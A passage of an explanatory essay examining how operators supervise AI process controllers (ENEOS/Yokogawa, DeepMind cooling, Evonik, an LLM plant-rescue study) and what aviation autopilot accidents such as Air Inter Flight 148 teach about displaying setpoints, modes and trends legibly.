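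It is surprising that the operators were nervous after six months of typing in the controller's settings. One possible reason is that they had entered only the settings they accepted, which may have excluded the strangest ones. Another is that the controller could now operate two valves at the same time, which plant staff told Yokogawa a person cannot do. As with the steam on the paper machine, a move that looks wrong for one valve may make sense in combination with the other. Both explanations are guesses, because Yokogawa doesn't describe the moves that prompted the calls.

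The staff say that operators are now comfortable with the controller and that people can learn new techniques by watching it. Moves that nobody could have predicted in the first week may become familiar later. But the operators could have become comfortable only because nothing went wrong. One staff member put the controller's reliability at 100%, which shows confidence but not that anyone could recognise a bad move.

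In a joint statement with ENEOS, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller had used 40% less steam than manual control and kept the column stable for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. By 2026, according to Control Global, it had been in routine use for more than four years. These results come from the supplier and its customer, and the comparison is with people adjusting valves by hand. We can't tell from them how much of the benefit came from the controller's strategy and how much from its fine or frequent adjustments.

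Operators can stop the controller and return to conventional control at any time. The controller also has to stay within fixed limits, and the plant's alarms and automatic safety systems work independently of it. These safeguards may be why the staff Yokogawa interviewed said they had no worries about letting AI control the plant, even though their colleagues on shift did.

### Does the ENEOS controller move in steps?

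Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant explains that it grew out of KDPP, an algorithm for training robots. FKDPP probably works in steps, but the companies' accounts don't say how large the steps are.

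Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, tested KDPP on a training rig with three water tanks. Water flows from the top tank through the middle one to the bottom one, and the controller has to keep the bottom tank 30% full by adjusting a valve that feeds the top tank. Every two seconds it picks one of five changes to the valve opening: −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points.

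The controller's five possible moves are increments and the valve starts closed, so the valve can still reach every whole percentage from 0 to 100. Someone watching the rig would know that the next move must be one of these five, but would have no time to consider it because the controller acts 200 times in less than seven minutes.

The controller learned through 30 practice runs, which took about four hours. Takami and colleagues compared two versions with a conventional control loop.

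| Controller | Time to settle | Average fill after settling (target 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional loop | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| KDPP, sensors read once per move | Did not settle reliably | 26.56% |
| KDPP, sensors read four times per move | 82 seconds | 31.36% |

Both learned versions had the same five moves, so the large difference between them came from the information they received. With one sensor reading per move, results varied widely across the ten repetitions. With four readings, the controller settled in less than half the time the conventional loop needed and barely overshot, but it held the water slightly too high, at 31.36% on average. Fixed steps could contribute to such an offset, but Takami and colleagues didn't try finer ones.

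The "factorial" part of FKDPP deals with commands that set several things at once. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related algorithm that splits up the action space to keep the computation manageable for a whole simulated chemical plant.

The step sizes from the water tanks don't transfer directly to the butadiene column, which is far larger and which operators adjusted every 15 minutes rather than every two seconds. But if the ENEOS controller also chooses from a short list of moves for each valve, its operators were startled despite the small number of options. That would show that a small action space isn't enough to make a controller easy to anticipate.

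The precision the column needs also limits how coarse the valve movements could be. Plant staff say the present controller keeps the liquid within about 5% of its target, and they would like to reduce this to 2%. Large valve movements might be acceptable at 5% but too crude at 2%.

### Cooling plants with a step size for every setpoint

The cooling controller that DeepMind, Google and Trane tested changed its setpoints in steps only because the equipment wasn't precise enough for finer changes. Engineers entered the step sizes separately for each building, and Luo and colleagues don't report them, so we can't tell whether an operator would have considered them coarse.

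One trial took place at a university and the other in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the buildings' comfort and safety limits about as well as the rule-based controller did. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger compared with a typical building's controls.

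The rule-based controller was probably easier to predict. For example, it kept a fixed temperature for the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers outside. The learned controller varied this temperature and usually set it lower. The towers then used more electricity, but the chillers saved more than that. Because the learned controller also moved in steps, the 9 to 13% difference doesn't measure how much energy coarse commands waste. The learned controller saved energy by responding to the weather and the load.

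The learned controller would have been hard to predict whatever the step size. It retrained every day on the latest data, so the same conditions could produce different commands from one day to the next. About 5% of the time, it also experimented by choosing a command that looked promising but had an uncertain effect, to learn from the result. With a command every five minutes, that is about 14 experiments per full day of operation, and an operator who thought one of them was odd might have been right.

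The water supplied to the building had to be no warmer than 45 °F (7.2 °C) at the main sensor. The sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the main one, so when that chiller was set to 45 °F, the main sensor read 43 °F. The learned controller found from the data that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and stay within the limit, which saved energy and was one of its best decisions. The command was a whole number that any operator could read at a glance, but an operator who knew about the 45 °F limit and not about the faulty calibration would have had good reason to override it.

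Acceptable operation was also hard to define for the software. Facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a rule, but they had never had to write down all the rules in advance. The final list had 59 constraints on commands and 24 on measurements. Some of them conflicted, and at times they left the controller with no permitted command.

When that happened, or when the controller broke a constraint by more than the permitted amount, the building automatically returned to rule-based control. Luo and colleagues don't report how often people used the manual switch, or whether they used it because they couldn't understand a command. A log of those occasions would have been better evidence of legibility than the energy savings.

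### Advice on a dashboard

Evonik, a German chemical company, keeps the operator in charge of every change. On 16 November 2026, its magazine described COMPAS, a system that advises operators at plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One use is purifying 1-butene, a raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules.

Detailed simulations of such a plant can take hours, which is too slow for day-to-day decisions. The COMPAS team therefore simulated more than a million operating scenarios in advance and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. The system reads current plant data and displays its recommendation on a dashboard, and the operator decides what to do with it. Evonik reports that in the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%.

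Evonik doesn't say how large the recommended changes are, how often they arrive or how many of them operators accept. The savings result from both the software's advice and the operators' decisions. If operators round the recommendations when they enter them, for example, the reported savings already reflect any loss from rounding.

Coarse levels might reduce the energy savings here. Plants like these usually run with a safety margin, using more energy than necessary to be sure that the product is pure enough. COMPAS saves energy by helping operators find the point at which the product just meets its specification. The best setting is then close to a limit, so a plant like this would need finer steps than one whose best setting is far from any limit.

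Google's operators complained that entering recommendations by hand took too much effort. Evonik has kept the manual step, and its article doesn't mention this complaint. The difference could be due to how often the advice changes, but a company magazine is also unlikely to publish complaints.

### Three commands at a time

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) restricts the kinds of command that software can give but leaves the numbers in them continuous. In the study, language models try to rescue a simulated chemical plant after equipment fails. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone, and it has ordinary control loops and automatic safety shutdowns that the models cannot bypass.

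The model can use five types of command:

- change the setpoint of one of eight control loops
- change the rate at which raw material enters the plant
- start a standby pump
- request an auxiliary operation, such as emergency cooling
- do nothing

Each plan may contain at most three commands and must include a justification. Before any command reaches the plant, software checks that it has the right form and falls within the permitted range. For example, a reactor temperature must be between 325 and 340 K (about 52 to 67 °C), but the model's command can specify any value in that range.

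This grammar is easy to learn, but it allows many plans. The eight setpoints, the feed rate, the five standby pumps and the two auxiliary operations that the paper names make 16 things to act on. Choosing one to three of them gives 696 combinations, before counting the values each setpoint could take. The cap of three commands does keep each plan short enough for a person to read.

Vyas and Mercangöz tested four language models in 20 scenarios with one or more faults. Without intervention, the plant shut down in 18 of them. They also compared ways of checking a plan before carrying it out. The same language model could review the plan in a second call, a simulation could predict its effects over the next 30 minutes, or fixed rules could check that the plan cited real evidence and followed procedure. The table gives the number of shutdowns in the main set of tests.

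| Language model | No further check | Reviewed by a model | Simulated first | Checked by rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

For the first three models, nearly all of the improvement came before any further checking. The checks mattered most for Llama, the smallest model. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two shutdowns could be chance. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones might do better.

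The simplest command, starting a standby pump, was also the most reliable. When a single pump failed, the models could generally keep the plant running this way. The command worked because a spare pump was available rather than because the command was coarse, since a pump that is either on or off has no setpoint to round.

A simple command could also do harm. In an earlier set of tests, a drum that collects liquid at the top of the distillation column sprang a leak. GPT-5 nano, working without further checks, lowered the setpoint for the amount of liquid in the drum. The control loop then drew off more liquid, and the plant shut down at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 if there had been no intervention. An operator would have understood the command immediately but needed to know about the leak to see that it was wrong. With simulation, the software instead reduced the feed rate and raised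 a temperature setpoint, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

A restricted set of actions may also leave out the one that a situation requires. In four scenarios, the condenser, which turns vapour back into liquid, lost most of its cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz searched a list of permitted actions and found that no single one could keep the plant within its safety limits. A combination of actions might have worked, or the plant might have needed different equipment.

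The tests paused the simulated plant while the software made its decisions, so delays did not affect the results. The average decision took between 8 seconds and almost 7 minutes, depending on the language model and the type of check. In the fastest scenario, a failed pump shuts the plant down about 7 minutes after the fault begins. The slowest version could spend nearly all of that time on one decision, leaving a human supervisor almost no time to read even a short plan. No operators took part in the study, but Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that people could work through the same scenarios, with the same information and time limits, for comparison.

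## When do levels mislead the person in charge?

An operator can read a command correctly and still misunderstand what the machine is doing, because rounding hides it or the command omits something the operator needs to know.

### What the number can hide

Suppose operators must check the humidity whenever the chilled-water setpoint is above 8 °C. The controller runs at 8.4 °C for a week, but the screen rounds this to 8 and nobody checks. One remedy is to round the command as well, so that the setpoint really is 8 °C. Another is to show 8.4 on the screen. In either case, software that triggers the check should use the exact value.

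When the controller itself is restricted to levels, the setpoint on the screen is correct but can hide a slow drift in the value the controller would prefer. Suppose the levels are 2.5 °C apart and a failing sensor raises the preferred temperature by 0.2 °C a day, starting from 6.4 °C. The operator sees a steady 7.5 °C for eleven days. On the twelfth, the preferred temperature reaches 8.8 °C, just over the boundary, and the command jumps to 10 °C. To reveal such a drift sooner, the software should also record the unrounded value and raise an alert if it has moved a long way since last week.

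Showing an exact value is not always enough either. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a page mainly about a later accident, describes how an Eastern Airlines jet crashed in the Everglades near Miami in 1972. The autopilot was accidentally disconnected while the crew were dealing with a landing-gear problem, and they didn't notice the slow descent that followed.

The jump from 7.5 to 10 °C can also mislead. An operator who sees it will probably look for a large, recent cause, although the preferred temperature may only have risen from 8.74 to 8.76 °C. Pilots face a similar problem when a small change makes an autopilot switch modes. A human-factors team at the FAA (1996) described Boeing aircraft that follow a programmed descent path until the airspeed exceeds a tolerance, then switch to controlling speed instead. A small change in the on-screen label, from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD", is the pilots'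 only notice that the aircraft will leave the path and probably miss its next altitude target. In 1994, a mode change of this kind contributed when a Tarom Airbus A310 stalled over Paris-Orly, after the aircraft had exceeded the speed limit for its flaps.

Hysteresis stops a command from cycling between two levels but doesn't make the jump smaller. Using finer steps or moving gradually from one level to the next does reduce the jump. The screen can also warn the operator that a boundary is close.

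### When "33" could mean two things

The meaning of a label can also depend on the mode. Suppose "economy" means 10 °C when a building is occupied and 12.5 °C when it is empty. If the occupancy sensor fails during a meeting, the screen still shows "economy" while the rooms get warmer. Showing "economy, 12.5 °C" would avoid the ambiguity.

A more serious ambiguity may have contributed to the crash of Air Inter Flight 148. On the night of 20 January 1992, the Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes a late change of approach that gave the crew a lot to do at once. The captain had correctly worked out that the published slope was a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft began to descend at the right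 place, but at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800, and hit the mountain about a minute later.

Pilots set the descent with a knob and a small display window on the autopilot panel. The same knob and window served two modes.

| | Angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | −3.3 | −33 |
| Meaning | 3.3 degrees downwards | 3,300 feet per minute downwards |
| One click of the knob | 0.1 degrees | 100 feet per minute |
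| Clicks from zero | 33 | 33 |
| Descent rate on this approach | About 800 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |

The hand movement was therefore the same in both modes, and the displayed numbers differed only by a decimal point. Letters in the window also identified the mode, but the digits were three times as large. The button for changing modes was some distance from the knob, while an identical button beside the knob did something else.

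The Commission of Investigation could not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. It considered two explanations "quite probable". In one, the crew thought the autopilot was in angle mode, because they had forgotten to change modes or had pressed the wrong button. In the other, they knew it was in vertical speed mode but dialled in the briefed number mechanically. The investigators thought a fault in the panel very improbable but couldn't rule it out. Nothing had recorded what the window showed. According to the FAA page, the investigators called the mode error "highly probable", which is stronger than the official report's wording.

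The investigators could not show that the panel's layout had caused the error, though they thought it made such errors more likely. Pilots in training mixed up the modes fairly often but usually noticed quickly. From reported incidents, the investigators estimated that crews failed to notice for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours.

The crew did not notice the steep descent, whatever its cause. They were concentrating on lining up with the runway, and they communicated little and skipped required height checks. Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system.

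The instruments did not warn the pilots very effectively. The needle for vertical speed stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, so it looked the same at 2,100 as at 3,300. Beyond that point, the pilots had to read a two-digit number, which had turned amber. The bars of the flight director, which shows pilots how to follow the selected path, were centred because the aircraft was following its command accurately. An instrument that compares the aircraft with its command can't show that the command is wrong.

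According to the FAA, the readout now includes the two missing zeros, so a vertical speed of −3,300 appears as "−3300". The Commission of Investigation had asked for an unambiguous readout in the usual units. It also wanted the selected angle or vertical speed to appear on the main flight display, where pilots could already check the selected heading, altitude and speed.

The accident shows that a short, familiar setpoint can be dangerously ambiguous. It doesn't show that operators misread levels a machine has chosen, because in both of the more likely explanations a pilot had chosen the setpoint and the autopilot carried it out. The step size contributed slightly to the ambiguity, because vertical speeds always came in hundreds and the designers could leave off the last two digits. With steps of 500 feet per minute, nobody could have selected 3,300, but "−30" would still have looked like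 "−3.0".

TCAS had a similar fault when its spoken instruction left out the direction. In both cases, a complete label would have helped without changing the number of available values.

Reducing the number of modes might help more than reducing the number of levels. The FAA team listed five modes that pilots could use for a descent. None of the airlines that commented needed every mode on their aircraft, but each mode was wanted by at least one airline. A later report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, recommended that designers reduce the number and complexity of autopilot modes in the longer term.

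### Levers that stay at "climb"

A label can also show what the machine is allowed to do rather than what it is doing. Suppose a dashboard shows "Chillers: 3" because the controller may run up to three, although only one is running. An operator in a warm building could conclude that the cooling is already at full power. The label "1 running, 3 available" would prevent this mistake.

The thrust levers of the A320 set the maximum thrust that the automation may use, so their position does not show the actual thrust. After take-off, the pilot puts them in a notch marked "climb" and normally leaves them there while the automation varies the thrust. On Flight 148, the levers were in the climb position while the engines idled and the aircraft descended into the mountain.

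On most Boeing aircraft, the thrust levers move as the automation changes the thrust. *An extra set of hands*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, calls this a subtle clue for the crew. Pilots can see or feel the levers move without reading a gauge.

The notches have advantages too. In *British Airways Airbus A320 Pilots' Autothrust Survey*, Last and Alder (1991) reported the views of the airline's pilots and concluded that the Airbus design was better for engaging the system and selecting standard power settings, while moving levers were better for disengaging it and showing what it was doing. They suggested levers that keep the notches but also move between idle and climb. Pilots would then have a few distinct positions for their own choices and continuous movement to show the automation's choices.

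Some pilots think fixed thrust levers encourage better habits. In the forum post *Thrust levers*, an Airbus pilot posting as Uplinker (2015) argued that they force him to keep checking his instruments, including the speed trend arrow and the blue arcs that show changes in commanded thrust. He added that he had never flown with levers that the automation moves.

The most direct experimental evidence favours moving levers. In *Pilot performance in automated cockpits*, eight recently licensed pilots handled problems and failures in a simulator with both designs. With moving levers, they typically detected problems sooner and were more certain how much thrust the engines were producing. They also preferred moving levers afterwards. The sample was small, and experienced A320 pilots might have done better with the fixed design.

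The pilots were especially likely to notice when the levers failed to move as expected. The researchers suggested that moving levers mainly helped pilots check that an intended action was happening, and were less useful for alerting them to a surprise. This may explain why the levers don't always help. BCA's *The Human Engine Interface* (2020) describes a crash in the Netherlands in which three pilots in a Boeing cockpit noticed neither the visual cues nor five audible warnings until the stall warning, which came too late. The levers had moved back to idle, but this probably looked normal at first because the crew were hurrying to lose height.

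The pilots' expectations would also have mattered on Flight 148. The Commission of Investigation calculated that moving levers would have ended up about a fifth of their range from their normal approach position. They would have moved in the direction the pilots expected, and the investigators thought the movement would have made only a marginal difference.

Evidence from other cockpit controls also suggests that movement helps. Field and Harris (1998) surveyed 157 airline pilots for *A comparative survey of the utility of cross-cockpit linkages* and concluded that removing the movement from controls may have weakened communication between the aircraft and its pilots, and between the two pilots. That survey recorded opinions, but Wolfert (2024) measured performance for *The Effects of Haptic Feedback on a Pilot Monitoring's Performance*, testing 20 airline pilots in an A320 simulator while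 another pilot deliberately flew some landings badly. The monitoring pilots prevented a hard landing 90% of the time when the two control sticks moved together, and 10% of the time when the sticks moved separately, as they do on the real aircraft. The sticks showed what another person was doing, though, so the result may not apply to thrust levers driven by automation.

Pilots can choose the wrong position with either lever design. In February 2026, New Zealand's accident investigators asked Airbus to revise its manuals so that pilots fully understand the risk of positioning the thrust levers unintentionally (TAIC's *Recommendation 004/26* (2026)).

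A control panel, like a lever, can show what the operator requested rather than what the equipment is doing. The FAA team found that on some aircraft, a mode button lights up when a pilot presses it, even if the mode doesn't engage. A chiller panel should therefore show the requested setpoint, the setpoint the equipment has accepted, and the measured water temperature separately.

### Knowing the level but not the reason

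On a hot afternoon, the chilled-water setpoint rises from 7.5 to 10 °C. The operator knows the new setpoint, but not whether the controller chose it because half the building is empty or because a broken sensor is reporting cold rooms. If the sensor is broken, the operator should override the controller.

People could easily mistake a clear command for a well-founded one. The behaviour of Flight 148's captain suggests how. He had put off moving to the A320 for as long as he could. Seven weeks before the accident, he was flying another A320 when it unexpectedly descended at 5,000 feet per minute until he overrode the autopilot. Yet during the final approach of Flight 148, he and the co-pilot almost completely stopped checking the descent.

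The Commission of Investigation thought that a generally cautious pilot could still trust particular functions completely, especially simple autopilot modes like those on older aircraft. When the speed rose, the captain extended the airbrakes without questioning why. The investigators took this mainly as a sign that he was almost totally confident the autopilot would do what he thought he had asked. They also pointed out that nobody can supervise a machine without some confidence in it, because otherwise they would have to check it constantly.

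This is an interpretation of one pilot's state of mind, so it doesn't show that coarse commands cause overconfidence. To test that, researchers comparing coarse and fine setpoints could also ask operators how sure they are that each command is right. If operators felt surer with coarse setpoints but were right no more often, the coarse setpoints would be causing overconfidence.

Showing the controller's scores for the other levels would let the operator spot a close decision but not a bad measurement. A controller that receives falsely low room temperatures may score 10 °C far above the rest. The operator also needs to see the room temperatures behind the choice, preferably from a second set of sensors.

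### Showing more than the level

The screen could show the exact preferred value and its trend, the predicted result of the command, or the limit that forced the choice. These could appear alongside the levels or sometimes replace them.

An exact value with a trend line is the best remedy for hidden drift. If the operator only watches the controller, a display such as "8.6 °C, up 0.2 since yesterday" could replace levels, and the plant would avoid the drawbacks of rounding. If the operator also has to enter setpoints by hand or look them up in a procedure, levels are still useful, and the trend can be shown with them. The screen might show the commanded level of 7.5 °C beside the unrounded value of 8.6 °C and mark the next boundary at 8.75 °C. At a rise of 0.2 °C a day, the operator would have about 18 hours' notice of the jump to 10 °C. But the operator can't tell from a trend why the value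 is rising.

A prediction is more useful when people can judge the outcome better than the setpoint. Few people know whether 10 °C is a sensible water temperature this afternoon, but most would object if told that meeting rooms will reach 27 °C by four o'clock. Such a prediction could replace levels for someone who mainly approves or rejects commands.

On Flight 148, a side view of the predicted path could have shown the aircraft heading into high ground. The planned slope would have taken it over the crash site at an altitude of about 4,000 feet, roughly 1,400 feet above the point of impact. The pilots had a detailed map of their horizontal route but no similar display of their vertical path. The Commission of Investigation recommended studying displays that would show the vertical path, the terrain and safe altitudes.

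Predictions can also give false reassurance. If a chiller controller and its prediction use the same broken sensor, the screen will show comfortable rooms while people in them complain. The operator can catch this by comparing earlier predictions with the temperatures the rooms actually reached.

Naming the limit works best when the preferred setpoint lies on it. "8.4 °C, the warmest that keeps humidity below 60%" explains a number that would otherwise look arbitrary. Such labels could also replace levels near a moving limit, where rounding does the most harm. The MPC displays that highlight active limits use the same idea. When no limit determines the setpoint, the label has to describe a trade-off, such as slightly less comfort for a lower electricity bill, which is harder to do in a few words.

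Unlike levels, none of these displays gives the operator a short list of every possible command in advance. They also take time to read, and an operator who has only five seconds may be better off with a single instruction.

Anything added to the screen also has to appear where the operator is looking. On the A320, a box appeared around a new autopilot mode for ten seconds, but pilots could read the letters inside only if they were looking within about two degrees of them. During the final descent of Flight 148, the captain and co-pilot were watching their position relative to the runway.
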